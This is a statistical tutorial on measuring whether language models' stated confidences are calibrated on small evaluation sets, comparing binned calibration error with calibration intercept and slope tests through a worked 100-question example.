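# Testing whether a language model's confidence is calibrated when the evaluation set is small

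## What is tested: stated confidence against right and wrong answers

A language model's confidence in an answer is the probability it assigns to that answer being right. Calibration is how closely these probabilities match how often the answers are right. If a model gives 80% confidence to a large number of answers and 80% of them are right, its confidence at that level is calibrated. Rain forecasters and medical statisticians were checking the calibration of their predictions long before anyone applied the test to language models.

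Accuracy alone does not tell a user which answers to trust. In *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation*, Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense (2026) compare two models that are each right 90% of the time. If a model's confidence drops on the 10% it gets wrong, a user can check those answers, but if it stays high throughout, the user can't use it to tell wrong answers from right ones. They also checked the public reports for nine recent model families, including GPT-5.5, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3.5 Flash, and found no calibration results. Anyone who wants to know a model's calibration usually has to measure it themselves, often with a small number of questions.

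Machine learning researchers mostly report the expected calibration error (ECE), which they compute by sorting answers into bins by confidence and averaging the gap between confidence and accuracy over the bins. Researchers who validate clinical risk models start from the same kind of data but fit a short regression, which yields a calibration intercept and a calibration slope, and they can test both against their ideal values. The question here is whether someone with tens to hundreds of scored answers should use these tests instead of the binned average.

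### From an evaluation to pairs

Each question in an evaluation contributes a pair (c, y), where c is the model's stated confidence and y is 1 if the answer is right and 0 if it is wrong. Standard calibration measures use only these pairs.

Boie, Reis and colleagues (2026), in *Calibration of Self-Reported Confidence and Accuracy of Large Language Models*, applied this procedure to medical multiple-choice questions. They drew 100 questions from each of 20 specialties and gave them to six models. A first prompt asked for an explanation and the letter of the correct option. A second prompt repeated the question together with the model's answer and asked for a score from 0, "definitely uncertain", to 100, "definitely certain". Dividing the score by 100 gave c, and comparing the letter with the answer key gave y. Because the scale is worded in terms of certainty, a score of 70 is not quite a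 claim to be right 70% of the time, but the calculation uses it as one.

Free-text answers need a grader. Scale Labs, which runs a leaderboard for the expert-level question set Humanity's Last Exam, prompts each model for a final answer and a confidence, and has a second model compare the answer with the reference answer. A grading mistake appears in the data as a confident error or a lucky guess, and no calibration measure separates it from a real one.

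Kim and Kang (2026), in *Same Answer, Different Confidence*, add that the confidence and the correctness label must both refer to the answer the model gave. It is easy to break this rule by pairing the probability the model assigns to the reference answer with the correctness of the model's own answer.

### Where the confidence comes from

The simplest way to get a confidence estimate from a model is to ask it for a percentage. This works with any model that follows instructions, and the stated percentage is what users see. *ConfidenceBench* (2026) collected stated confidences from 15 models on 200 questions, without using internal probabilities. It notes that these numbers may partly reflect how a model follows instructions and how the prompt frames the request. A test of stated confidence therefore evaluates the model and its prompt together.

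Token probabilities are a second source of confidence scores. A language model writes text in small units called tokens and computes a probability for each one. Multiplying the probabilities of an answer's tokens gives the probability of the whole answer, but this product shrinks as answers get longer, so researchers often use the geometric mean instead. For three tokens with probabilities 0.9, 0.5 and 0.6, the product is 0.27 and the geometric mean is about 0.65. Neither number is defined as the probability that the answer is right.

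The token score also depends on the text that precedes the answer. Kim and Kang tested five open models on four datasets, changing only that text and keeping each answer and its label fixed. After a bare question, the mean token score was 0.149 overall and was below accuracy in 18 of the 20 combinations of model and dataset. After the prompt that had produced the answer, it was 0.732 overall and was above accuracy in all 20. The same answers could therefore look underconfident or overconfident.

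Token probabilities may also be unavailable. Seven of the nine models in *The Score Granularity Gap in Black-Box LLM Classification* (2026) did not expose them, and *Rethinking Verbalized Confidence for LLM-as-a-Judge* (2026) describes newer closed models as increasingly restrictive. When token probabilities are available, they can be combined with stated confidence. *On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models* (2026) takes the probabilities of the ten digits that could follow "0." in a stated confidence and uses them to compute a weighted average of the midpoints of the digits' ranges. A model that puts 60% on the digit 8 and 40% on 9 gets a confidence of 0.6 × 0.85 + 0.4 × 0.95 = 0.89.

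The third source is agreement among repeated samples. *A Semantic-Sampling Framework for Evaluating Calibration in Open-Ended Question Answering* (2026) describes the method for five commercial models. Each model generates 50 responses to each question, a judge model groups them by meaning, and the share in the largest group is the confidence. The method needs no access to a model's internals, but it takes 50 responses per question, and using only a few introduces its own error. Resin, Yang and Gneiting (2026), in *Hierarchies of Calibration*, point out that frequencies from a random sample are not calibrated in the full sense even when the sample comes from the right distribution. Suppose "yes" is the true answer to 70% of a set of questions, and a model answers "yes" to each of them with probability 70%. With four samples per question, all four will be "yes" about 24% of the time (0.7 to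 the fourth power). The confidence in "yes" is then 100%, but "yes" is right only 70% of the time.

The three sources can give different confidence values for the same answers, so a calibration result should be reported with the source used. The statistics below apply to all three.

### Four levels of calibration

The definition given at the start can be written as

P(Y = 1 | C = c) = c for every value c that the model uses,

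where C is the confidence and Y the label. It describes a whole population of questions, of which an evaluation contains a sample. For a multiple-choice question a model can also spread probability over all the options, which leads to further definitions, but here only the chosen answer counts.

In *A calibration hierarchy for risk models was defined* (2016), Van Calster, Nieboer and colleagues made this definition the third of four levels of calibration, each of which implies the ones below it. They were writing about models that predict a patient's risk of some event. For a language model, the event is a right answer.

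*Mean calibration* requires only that average confidence equal accuracy, so a model can pass even if none of its stated confidence levels is correct. For example, a model might give 60% confidence to half its answers and 90% to the other half, and be right on 70% of the first half and 80% of the second. Its average confidence and its accuracy are both 75%.

The model just described fails *weak calibration*, which requires a mean calibration intercept of 0 and a calibration slope of 1. Both come from a logistic regression of right and wrong answers on the logit of confidence, log(c/(1−c)), which is 0 at 50% and positive above it. A negative intercept means that confidence is too high overall. A slope below 1 means that the confidences are too spread out, with high ones too high and low ones too low. This model has an intercept of 0 and a slope of about 0.3. The Cox recalibration test checks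 jointly whether the intercept is 0 and the slope is 1.

*Moderate calibration* is the definition in the formula above. Van Calster and colleagues simulated 10,000 patients to show how a model can be weakly calibrated but not moderately calibrated. One predictor affected the outcome through its logarithm, and they fitted a model that used the raw value. The intercept and slope were perfect, but a flexible curve of observed event rates against predicted risk deviated from the diagonal because the predictions were too high in some ranges and too low in others.

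*Strong calibration* requires correct probabilities for every combination of characteristics available to the model. A language model that always says 70%, and is right 70% of the time, is moderately calibrated. Suppose half the questions are arithmetic and half are legal, and the model gets 90% of the arithmetic questions right but only 50% of the legal ones. It is then not strongly calibrated, and a lawyer who relies on the 70% will be misled. Van Calster and colleagues consider strong calibration utopian for empirical work and aim for moderate calibration instead. They prove that moderate calibration, unlike weak calibration, guarantees that decisions based on the model do no worse, on a standard measure of clinical benefit, than treating everybody or treating nobody.

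Checking the moderate level means estimating a whole curve, which takes more data than estimating the intercept and slope used to check the weak level. Van Calster, McLernon and colleagues (2019), in *Calibration*, accept that with a small dataset one may reasonably assess only the weak level. But people usually mean the moderate level, which is one level higher, when they say "calibrated".

### Null hypothesis, p-value, size and power

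A calibrated model gets about 80% of its 80% answers right, but the exact share varies by chance from batch to batch. A statistical test of calibration therefore starts from a null hypothesis, an assumption that the data may contradict, that each answer is correct with exactly the probability the model stated. Henzi, Puke and colleagues (2022), in *A safe Hosmer-Lemeshow test*, write it as E(Yᵢ | Pᵢ) = Pᵢ for every item i, where P is the stated probability and E(Y | P) is the chance of a right answer given that probability. Under this assumption, each answer is like the toss of a weighted coin that lands on "right" with the stated probability.

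For example, a model might give ten answers, each at 90% confidence, and get six right. If the null hypothesis holds and the answers are independent, the chance of six or fewer right answers is 1.3%. This is a one-sided p-value, which is the probability under the null hypothesis of a result at least as far below expectation as the one observed, not the probability that the model is calibrated.

A test at the 5% level rejects the null hypothesis when the p-value is 5% or less. With ten answers at 90% confidence, it rejects when six or fewer are right, because a calibrated model would get seven or fewer right 7.0% of the time. The *size* of a test is how often it rejects a calibrated model, which here is 1.3%. The test is valid because its size is below 5%, but it is more conservative than the 5% level requires. *Power* is how often the test rejects a model that is miscalibrated in a particular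 way. If the true accuracy at 90% confidence is 70%, six or fewer answers are right 35% of the time, so the test misses a gap of 20 percentage points about two times in three.

Researchers measure a test's size and power by simulation because they don't know whether the null hypothesis is true on real data. Ebrahim (2026), in *Tabular foundation models are not a shortcut to calibrated clinical risk prediction*, drew artificial outcomes from the risks predicted by three neural networks, so the predictions were calibrated by construction. At the 5% level, 11 tests rejected the null hypothesis between 4.5% and 5.9% of the time. In simulations with known true risks, pooled across several evaluation set sizes, the Cox test rejected it about 40% of the time when predictions were off by one percentage point on average, and about 98% of the time when they were off by five. A power figure is hard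 to interpret without the number of items and the kind of miscalibration.

If a model states 100% confidence and the answer is wrong, chance cannot explain the error, so the null hypothesis is false regardless of the results on the other questions.

### Confidences fixed before scoring

Much of the statistical literature on calibration tests covers a different situation, in which an analyst fits a regression to some data and then tests whether it fits those same data. The fitting has already pulled the predictions towards the outcomes. In the simulation with 10,000 patients, Van Calster and colleagues computed the calibration intercept and slope on the data used to fit the model, so both came out perfect. Maximum likelihood, the standard fitting method, forces them to 0 and 1 on those data.

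The Hosmer-Lemeshow test, the most common calibration test in medicine, sorts predictions into g groups and adds up the squared differences between observed and expected counts, each divided by the expected count. Henzi and colleagues give its large-sample reference distribution as chi-square with g degrees of freedom if the data were not used to fit the model, and g − 2 if they were. In a language model evaluation, the confidences are set before anyone scores the answers and without using the labels, so g is correct. With ten groups and a statistic of 17, the p-value is 0.074 with g degrees of freedom and 0.030 with g − 2. An evaluator who uses g − 2 will reject calibrated models too often.

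Other warnings in the literature apply only to fitted models. *Shrinkage invalidates the Hosmer-Lemeshow test* (2026) shows that after penalized regression, which pulls coefficients towards zero, a common form of the test can reject correct models almost every time. The problem comes from testing a model on the data used to fit it, so it doesn't arise when the confidences are fixed.

The model's stated confidences are no longer fixed if the evaluator uses the test questions to adjust them. If someone rescales the confidences to match the model's accuracy on 100 questions, then tests the rescaled values on the same 100, those values have been fitted to the test set. Trying five prompts and keeping the one with the best calibration on those questions causes the same problem to a lesser degree. Testing on a fresh set of questions solves the problem in both cases.

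### A running example

A model answers 100 questions and states one of four confidences for each.

| Stated confidence | Answers | Right answers expected if calibrated | Right answers observed | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 25 | 15 | 14 | 56% |
| 70% | 25 | 17.5 | 16 | 64% |
| 80% | 25 | 20 | 17 | 68% |
| 90% | 25 | 22.5 | 18 | 72% |
| All (mean 75%) | 100 | 75 | 65 | 65% |

The model answers 65 of the 100 questions correctly, but its stated confidences imply 75. Accuracy rises with confidence, so the confidences are somewhat informative, but accuracy rises by only 16 points while confidence rises by 30. The shortfall grows from one answer in the lowest-confidence group to four and a half in the highest. This looks like overconfidence that is worst at high confidence. But each group has only 25 answers, and a calibrated model would also miss its expected counts, sometimes by several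 answers, so the shortfall could be due to either miscalibration or chance.

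## What the binned calibration error reports when items are few

In the running example, the model falls short of its stated confidence at all four levels. The expected calibration error (ECE) condenses those shortfalls into one number. An evaluator sorts the n answers into B bins by confidence. If bin b holds n_b answers, with mean confidence conf_b and accuracy acc_b, then

ECE = Σ_b (n_b/n) · |acc_b − conf_b|.

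A root-mean-square (RMS) version squares the gaps before averaging and takes the square root at the end:

RMS error = √( Σ_b (n_b/n) · (acc_b − conf_b)² ).

With one bin for each stated confidence, the gaps in the running example are 4, 6, 12 and 18 percentage points. Each bin holds a quarter of the answers, so the ECE is 0.10 and the RMS error is 0.114. The RMS error is never below the ECE for the same bins, because squaring gives large gaps more weight.

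Neither formula specifies how to choose the bins, and *Measuring Calibration in Deep Learning* (2019) notes that the original definition of ECE didn't either. Equal-width bins divide the confidence range from 0 to 1 into intervals of the same length, however many answers fall in each. Equal-count bins sort the answers by confidence and divide them into groups of the same size. Roelofs, Cain and colleagues surveyed the field in *Mitigating Bias in Calibration Error Estimation* (2022) and found that 15 equal-width bins were the most popular choice.

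### How language model papers compute it now

There is still no standard way to compute binned calibration error. *Shared Experience, Separate Learning* (Ni, Bi and colleagues, 2026) uses ECE with ten equal-width bins, while *Rethinking Uncertainty Evaluation in Large Language Models* (Matta, Naphade and Zou, 2026) uses the RMS error with 20 bins.

Another group of papers follows *Humanity's Last Exam* (Phan, Gatti and colleagues, 2025), which computes the RMS error with older code by Hendrycks and colleagues. By default, the code puts 100 answers in each bin, so the exam's 2,500 questions fill 25 bins. *HLE-Verified* (2026), a revision of the exam, keeps bins of 100. *AssertBench* (Lee and Chowdhary, 2025), which tests whether models stick to a fact when the user denies it, uses bins of 50.

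Papers and leaderboards often report calibration error without an interval, even when they give one for accuracy. The top entry on Scale Labs' leaderboard for Humanity's Last Exam has an accuracy of 54.80 ± 1.94 and a calibration error of 39. Ni and colleagues give ECE to three decimals in their tables, without intervals, although four of their five mathematics sets have only 30 to 45 questions, with ten responses to each. Their method, which trains a small separate network to predict from a model's internal state whether its answer is right, has an average ECE of 0.096 over the five sets. RLCR, which trains the model itself to state its confidence, averages 0.105. The 0.096 is also an average over five training runs, but all five use the same questions, so the averaging does not show how much the result would change with different questions.

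Borrowed code can also fail on small sets. pytorch-ood's *Source code for pytorch_ood.utils.metrics* contains a port of the Hendrycks calibration code, and its loop stops one bin early, leaving out the most confident answers. With 2,500 answers, it drops 100. With 100 to 199 answers, there is only one bin, so it drops every answer and returns an error of exactly 0. It would therefore score the running example as perfectly calibrated. With fewer than 100 answers, it crashes. Lee and Chowdhary's version counts the last bin and handles small sets.

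### Why chance alone makes it positive

In any one bin, a calibrated model's accuracy will be a little above or below its confidence. Over many evaluations, these gaps average to zero. ECE takes the absolute value of each gap before averaging across bins, so gaps of +5 and −5 points both add to the error.

The size of the effect follows in three steps. An answer with confidence c is right with probability c, so its outcome (1 or 0) has a standard deviation of √(c(1−c)). Call the average of these standard deviations s. If the bins are equally full, each has n/B answers, and the gap in a bin has a standard deviation of about s·√(B/n). The gap is roughly normally distributed around zero, and the absolute value of such a variable averages √(2/π), or 0.80, standard deviations. A calibrated model's ECE is therefore about

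s · √(2B/(πn)).

At the running example's four confidence levels, the standard deviations are 0.49, 0.46, 0.40 and 0.30, which average 0.41. With 15 equally full bins, a calibrated model with this mix of confidences would have an average ECE of roughly 0.13 on 100 answers, 0.04 on 1,000 and 0.013 on 10,000. ECE falls as the test set grows even if the model's calibration stays the same, which is one reason Lane (2025), in *A comprehensive review of classifier probability calibration metrics*, warns against comparing ECEs from test sets of different sizes.

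With the four bins in the running example, a calibrated model has an average ECE of 0.066, with a standard deviation of about 0.025. The observed ECE of 0.10 is about 1.4 standard deviations above that average. Concluding from it that the model's confidence is off by ten points on average would count a good deal of noise as miscalibration.

Subtracting 0.066 from 0.10 would not correct this, because the bias shrinks as the true gaps grow. The measured gap in a bin averages 0.80 standard deviations if the true gap is zero, 1.17 if it is one standard deviation, and 2.02 if it is two. In the running example, a standard deviation is about eight points per bin, so ECE would measure a true gap of 16 points almost without bias but greatly exaggerate one of 2 points.

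With the running example's mix, a calibrated model's RMS error is about 0.42 divided by the square root of the number of answers per bin. If the bin size is fixed, this floor does not fall as the test set grows. Bins of 100 answers give an RMS error of about 0.04 whether the test set has 2,500 questions or 25,000.

The table shows the results of both formulas for the designs described above, assuming that every bin holds the same number of items and that outcomes vary as much as in the running example.

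| Work | Measure and bins | Test set | Average for a calibrated model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scale Labs | RMS, 100 answers per bin | 2,500 questions | 0.04 |
| Lee and Chowdhary | RMS, 50 answers per bin | 2,000 facts | 0.06 |
| Matta and colleagues, main model | RMS, 20 equal-width bins | 1,500 questions | 0.05 |
| Matta and colleagues, nine more models | RMS, 20 equal-width bins | 200 questions | 0.13 |
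| Ni and colleagues, smallest sets | ECE, 10 equal-width bins | 30 questions, 300 responses | 0.06 to 0.19 |

The last row is a range because ten responses to one question are not independent. The lower figure would hold if they were, and the higher one would hold if all ten were always right or wrong together.

The floor matters less when calibration errors are large. The errors on Scale Labs' leaderboard run from 20 to 89 points, so a floor of 4 points is negligible there. Lee and Chowdhary found that the calibration error of OpenAI's o3-mini changed by about 68 points depending on whether the user affirmed or denied the fact, which is too much for binning noise to explain. But binning noise could explain a difference of 0.009 (0.9 points) between two methods on sets of 30 to 500 questions.

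Models that use few confidence levels also have an advantage, because empty bins contribute no noise. On one of Ni and colleagues' sets, RLCR put over 99% of its responses in the lowest or highest bin, while their own method spread its responses over many bins. If both were perfectly calibrated, RLCR would still tend to get the lower ECE. Matta and colleagues describe the extreme case, a model that reports its overall accuracy as its confidence in every answer. All its answers fall in one bin and its RMS error is exactly zero, but its confidence doesn't indicate which answers are right.

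### The bias in simulation

Roelofs and colleagues measured the bias by building artificial models whose true calibration error they could calculate. They started with the outputs of ten image classifiers from four network designs and three datasets. For each classifier, they fitted one smooth curve to how often each confidence occurred and another to the accuracy at each confidence. From these two curves they could calculate the true error and generate test sets of any size. They computed the bias as the average ECE over 1,000 such test sets minus the true error.

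One demonstration used a perfectly calibrated artificial model, samples of 200 items, and 15 equal-width bins. Over a million repetitions, the ECE was systematically well above zero. Across the paper's experiments, the bias grew as the true error shrank, and it was largest for perfectly calibrated models. These were image classifiers, but ECE uses only confidences and right-or-wrong labels, so the same bias occurs with language models, though its size differs because it depends on the distribution of confidences.

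The bias can also change which recalibration method is chosen. Roelofs and colleagues used ECE to choose among three methods for each of the ten classifiers. Standard ECE led to the same choice as their best estimate of the true calibration error for three classifiers, while a less biased version, described below, did so for seven.

Measured improvements in calibration are also smaller than the real ones, because the bias is larger after the improvement than before it. Kong, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Calibration without Ground Truth*, report that their method cuts the ECE of language models with 8 billion parameters by over 40%. If measured on a small test set, such a figure would understate the real reduction.

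Roelofs and colleagues then asked how large a miscalibration had to be for the binned estimators to detect it. They spread confidences evenly from 0 to 1, bent the accuracy curve away from the diagonal by varying amounts, and allowed a false alarm rate of 5%. With under 500 items, the estimators could reliably detect only errors above 10 percentage points. Detecting an error of 2 points required more than 10,000 items.

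### Gaps that cancel, and the missing sign

Binning can also make the error look too small. The model described earlier was right on 70% of the answers it gave with 60% confidence and 80% of those it gave with 90% confidence. With separate bins for the two levels, its ECE is 0.10. If one bin runs from 50% to 100%, the two gaps cancel and the ECE is 0. Roelofs and colleagues cite a proof that the binned error systematically underestimates the true one even with unlimited data.

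Wide bins can hide miscalibration, and narrow bins add noise. In simulations, the bin count that gave the least bias rose with the sample size, but it also depended on the true calibration curve, which the evaluator is trying to estimate. No bin count is reliable for every model, because the curve can cross the diagonal inside any bin, where overconfidence and underconfidence then cancel.

In the running example, confidence exceeds accuracy in all four bins, so merging them into two or one leaves the ECE at 0.10. With one bin, the ECE is the difference between 75% mean confidence and 65% accuracy. But merging all four bins into one lowers the average ECE of a calibrated model from 0.066 to 0.033, with about the same standard deviation. The observed 0.10 is then about 2.6 standard deviations above the average, instead of 1.4. Merging loses detail but strengthens the evidence for overconfidence,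 provided confidence really does exceed accuracy in every bin.

ECE also doesn't show whether a model is overconfident or underconfident. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025) gives the extreme case of a model that is always right and always states 0% confidence. Its calibration error is 100%, the same as for a model that is always wrong and always certain. Milder cases occur in practice. In April 2025, Scale AI tested OpenAI's o3 on GSM8k, a set of grade-school mathematics problems. The model was right 96.7% of the time with a mean confidence of 84%, and its calibration error was 24. A reader used to overconfident models who saw only the 24 would probably assume that o3 was overconfident too.

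Lane lists a signed version of ECE, which leaves out the absolute value. With the usual weights, the bins drop out of the formula and the result is overall accuracy minus mean confidence, or −0.10 in the running example. This shows only whether the model is overconfident or underconfident on average, because opposite gaps cancel. Reporting mean confidence next to accuracy gives the same information without a new metric.

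### Repairs

*Debiasing* estimates how much of each squared gap is due to chance and subtracts it. For a bin with accuracy a and n_b answers, the usual estimate of the chance part is a(1−a)/(n_b − 1). In the running example, the squared gaps average 0.0130 and the chance parts average 0.0093. The difference is 0.0037, so the debiased RMS error is 0.061, about half the uncorrected 0.114. For a calibrated model, the difference is negative about half the time, and reporting zero is then natural. Debiasing removes most of the upward bias but does not correct for gaps that cancel inside a bin.

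Equal-count bins gave less bias than equal-width bins for every binned estimator that Roelofs and colleagues tried. Most confidences in their data were high, so equal-width bins put nearly all the answers in the top bin and only a few in the others, where the measured accuracy was very noisy. However, Lane notes that some equal-count bins are wide and can hide variation in accuracy.

Equal-count bins have another problem with stated confidences, which tend to be round numbers. In the running example, fifteen equal-count bins would hold six or seven answers each, so the 25 answers at 80% would have to be split across several bins. The split would depend on the order of the questions in the file, so reordering the file could change the ECE. Using one bin per value avoids this when there are only a handful of distinct values.

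*Monotone bin choice* uses the data to choose the number of bins. Roelofs and colleagues' version, ECE-sweep, starts with two equal-count bins and adds more as long as accuracy does not fall from one bin to the next more confident one. The idea is that a sensible model is not less accurate when it is more confident, so a fall is probably noise. Moore, Roberts and colleagues use this method in *Human-Alignment, Calibration, and Activation Patterns in Large Language Model Uncertainty* (2026) for 30 open models, on sets as small as 421 and 504 questions.

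With equal-count bins, ECE-sweep had about a third less bias than the debiased estimator on the simulated classifiers with realistic miscalibration. The debiased estimator did better on perfectly calibrated models. The better choice therefore depends on how miscalibrated the model is, which makes it hard to choose when that is what you are trying to measure. ECE-sweep's assumption that accuracy rises with confidence is also less well supported for language models. Roelofs and colleagues justify it for classifiers trained by maximum likelihood, but a percentage that a language model writes out as text is not the output of such a classifier.

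*Smoothing* replaces the bins with a curve, for example by estimating the accuracy at 80% confidence from all answers, with the most weight on those near 80%. This prevents ECE from jumping when a single confidence moves slightly across a bin edge, a fault that Lane describes, but the evaluator has to choose how far "near" extends. The kernel estimator that Roelofs and colleagues tested had the least bias of the estimators they compared on perfectly calibrated models, but much more bias than the others on realistic ones. Lane also describes a method that averages over randomly placed bins. It did better than standard ECE in tests but not as well as two smoothed measures, and its value can change from run to run on the same data.

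With any of these repairs, an evaluator still needs a p-value or an interval to know how large the estimate would be by chance.

### Why a bootstrap interval can mislead

The bootstrap is the usual way to get an interval for a statistic when there is no simple formula for the interval. It draws n answers at random from the original n, with replacement, recomputes the statistic, and repeats this many times. The interval is the middle 95% of the results. This works well for accuracy because the resampled accuracies centre on the observed accuracy, which equals the true accuracy on average.

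Neither holds for ECE. The observed gaps already contain noise, and resampling adds more before the absolute values are taken. If the running example's model were calibrated, its true error would be 0, its observed ECE would average 0.066, and the resampled ECEs would average about 0.093. The interval would therefore be centered further from the true error than the original estimate was. Its lower end would also be above zero almost every time, because an average of absolute values is zero only if every bin matches exactly, so an evaluator who checked whether the interval contained zero would declare nearly every calibrated model miscalibrated.

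In the running example, the resampled ECEs average about 0.12, with an interval from roughly 0.05 to 0.20. The observed ECE of 0.10 is only 1.4 standard deviations above the average for a calibrated model, even though the interval looks like clear evidence of miscalibration.

Lane describes an alternative called consistency resampling, which resamples only the confidences and draws new right-or-wrong labels from an assumed calibration curve. If that curve is the diagonal, the evaluator can compare the observed ECE with the values a calibrated model would produce. This comparison tests whether the model could be calibrated, but it does not give an interval for how miscalibrated it is. Methods for computing such an interval exist for the squared calibration error, which is easier to correct for bias.

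## Estimating the calibration intercept and slope

The logistic regression behind the calibration intercept and slope shows which way a model errs and whether the error grows with confidence. *X-CAL* (2021), a paper on predicting survival times, traces its slope to the statistician David Cox, who used it in 1958 as a "measure of spread". Clinical researchers later adopted the regression to check risk models on new patients. For a language model's answers it reads

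logit P(correct) = a + b · logit(c).

The logit is the logarithm of the odds. A confidence of 90% means odds of 9 to 1, so its logit is log 9, or 2.20. Adding a to the logit multiplies the odds by a fixed factor, and multiplying the logit by b raises the odds to the power b. Either way, the result converts back to a probability between 0 and 1. If the model is calibrated, a is 0, b is 1 and the equation reduces to P(correct) = c.

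### Two fits to the same answers

The evaluator fits this equation twice. The evaluator first holds b at 1 and finds the shift a that makes the adjusted confidences add up to the number of right answers. In the running example, the stated confidences add up to 75, but only 65 answers are right. Subtracting 0.52 from every logit brings the sum down to 65.0, so the mean calibration intercept is −0.52. Its standard error is 1/√Σp(1−p), where p is each answer's adjusted confidence. Here Σp(1−p) is 20.8, so the standard error is 0.22.

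A shift of −0.52 multiplies the odds by about 0.6. At 90% confidence, it changes the odds from 9 to 1 to 5.4 to 1, or 84%. Subtracting the logit of mean confidence from the logit of accuracy gives −0.48 instead, because the logit is nonlinear and so the logit of an average generally differs from the average of the logits.

The second fit estimates a and b together. The adjusted confidences must still add up to 65, and they must also match how the right answers are distributed over low and high confidence. This gives a joint intercept of 0.17 (standard error 0.43) and a calibration slope of 0.38 (standard error 0.32). The fitted line converts each stated confidence into an estimated probability of being right. At a stated confidence of 60%, the logit is 0.41, so the fitted log odds are 0.17 + 0.38 × 0.41 = 0.32, which is a probability of 58%. At 90%, they are 0.17 + 0.38 × 2.20 = 1.00, a probability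 of 73%.

| Stated confidence | Observed accuracy | Fitted with slope held at 1 | Fitted with slope free |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 56% | 47% | 58% |
| 70% | 64% | 58% | 62% |
| 80% | 68% | 70% | 67% |
| 90% | 72% | 84% | 73% |

With the slope held at 1, the fit matches the total number of correct answers but is nine points too low at 60% confidence and twelve points too high at 90%. With the slope free, the fit is within two points at every confidence level. But the slope's standard error is large. A slope of 0 (confidence unrelated to correctness) is a little over one standard error below the estimate, and the ideal value of 1 is about two above it, so the slope needs a proper test more than the intercept does.

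Each fit takes one line of R. With x as the logit of confidence, the commands are glm(y ~ offset(x), family = binomial) and glm(y ~ x, family = binomial). An offset is a predictor whose coefficient is fixed at 1. The R package CalibrationCurves, available on CRAN, runs both fits and reports the intercept from the first. On its example data, the intercept is 0.22 and the slope is 0.82, so those predictions are too low on average and too extreme. Logistic regression in the Python library scikit-learn applies a penalty by default, which would lower the slope in the running example from 0.38 to about 0.34.

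### Why the intercepts differ

The running example has one intercept of −0.52 and another of 0.17, and both are correct. The second is the joint intercept, which gives the fitted log odds of a correct answer at 50% confidence, where the logit is 0. A value of 0.17 corresponds to 54% accuracy, but this is an extrapolation because the model never stated 50% confidence. The fitted line crosses the diagonal at about 57% confidence. Fitted accuracy is higher than confidence below that point and lower above it, where all the answers are. The joint intercept is therefore positive even though the model is overconfident at every level it used.

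The two intercepts differ more for the model from the start, which was right on 70% of the answers it gave with 60% confidence and 80% of those it gave with 90% confidence. Its mean calibration intercept is 0, but its joint intercept is 0.73. Someone who mistook the joint intercept for the mean calibration intercept would wrongly conclude that the model is strongly underconfident.

*Interpretable and Calibrated Classification of Clinical Data Using Supervised Feature Binarization* (2026) fits the intercept a and slope b together and then interprets a negative a as overall overprediction, but this interpretation holds only when b is 1.

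The mix-up can also show in the results. In *Assessing calibration and bias of a deployed machine learning malnutrition prediction model*, Liou, Scott and colleagues (2024) checked a model that a New York hospital system uses to flag malnourished patients and found an intercept of −1.17 and a slope of 1.37. They then corrected only the intercept, using one set of patients, and tested the result on a later set with almost the same rate of malnutrition. This should have brought the mean calibration intercept close to 0, but they report 0.36, with the slope still at 1.37. These figures would make sense if 0.36 is the joint intercept. A line with that intercept and slope crosses the diagonal at a predicted risk of 27%, close to the 23% of patients who were malnourished, so the corrected predictions would be about right on average.

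A paper that reports a calibration intercept should state whether the slope was estimated or fixed at 1. The fit with the slope fixed at 1 is the one to use for testing whether a model is overconfident overall.

### Signs and patterns

With the slope b fixed at 1, logit P(correct) = a + logit(c), where a is the mean calibration intercept and c is the model's confidence. The model is overconfident if a is negative, because accuracy is then below confidence at every level, and underconfident if a is positive.

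Some published descriptions reverse the meaning of the intercept's sign. *Machine learning-based clinical prediction modeling* (2020), a guide for clinicians, states that an intercept well above 0 means the probabilities are too high. *Natural language processing in low back pain and spine diseases*, a systematic review, gives the same rule. The confusion may come from a simpler statistic with the opposite sign. In *To Predict or Not to Predict*, Khallaf and Sharoff (2026) subtract accuracy from mean confidence and call the result calibration-in-the-large, which is also the clinical name for the mean calibration intercept. In the running example, their statistic is +0.10 and the intercept is −0.52, and both indicate overconfidence. When a paper gives a signed number without a formula, the safest check is to compare the paper's mean prediction with the observed rate.

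For the slope, suppose a is 0 and b is 0.5. At 90% confidence, the odds of being right fall from 9 to √9 = 3, which is an accuracy of 75%. At 10% confidence, they rise from 1/9 to 1/3, which is an accuracy of 25%. A slope below 1 means accuracy is closer to 50% than the stated confidence is, and a slope above 1 means it is further away. A slope of 0 means accuracy is the same at every confidence, and a negative slope means the model is right less often when it is more confident.

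The intercept and slope have to be interpreted together. Each row below describes a model that gives half its answers at 60% confidence and half at 90%.

| Mean calibration intercept | Slope | Joint intercept | Accuracy at 60% | Accuracy at 90% | Reading |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| −0.5 | 1 | −0.5 | 48% | 85% | Overconfident throughout |
| 0.5 | 1 | 0.5 | 71% | 94% | Underconfident throughout |
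| 0 | 0.3 | 0.73 | 70% | 80% | Right on average, confidences too spread out |
| 0 | 1.5 | −0.4 | 55% | 95% | Right on average, confidences too close together |
| −0.52 | 0.38 | 0.17 | 58% | 73% | Overconfident, mostly at high confidence |

The last row shows the running example's estimates. The joint intercept is far from 0 in the third and fourth rows, although average confidence is correct in both. In the last row, it has the wrong sign for an overconfident model.

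An intercept of 0 and a slope of 1 still mean only weak calibration, because the true curve may bend.

### When every confidence is above 50%

A language model rarely gives the answer it has chosen a confidence below 50%, so nearly all the logits are positive. This makes the joint intercept and the slope hard to estimate separately. The data determine the line's height well in the middle of the observed logits, but lines with different slopes can pass through that point. The steeper the line, the lower its height at a logit of 0, which is the joint intercept.

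Let m and s be the mean and standard deviation of the logits, weighting each answer by its fitted p(1−p), and let W be the sum of these weights. Then

correlation of a and b = −m/√(m² + s²), and standard error of b = 1/(s√W).

In the running example, m is 1.16, s is 0.65 and W is 22.4. The correlation between the estimated intercept and slope is −0.87, and the slope's standard error is 0.32. For a calibrated model that divides its answers equally among 90%, 95% and 99%, the correlation would be about −0.97. Two evaluations of the same model could then give quite different intercepts and slopes when the two are estimated jointly, but very similar estimates of accuracy at the confidences the model uses.

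Centring the logits removes most of the correlation. The average logit in the running example is 1.21, which corresponds to 77% confidence. The fit can use the distance from this average as its predictor, with the logit itself as an offset:

logit P(correct) = logit(c) + d + (b − 1)(logit(c) − 1.21).

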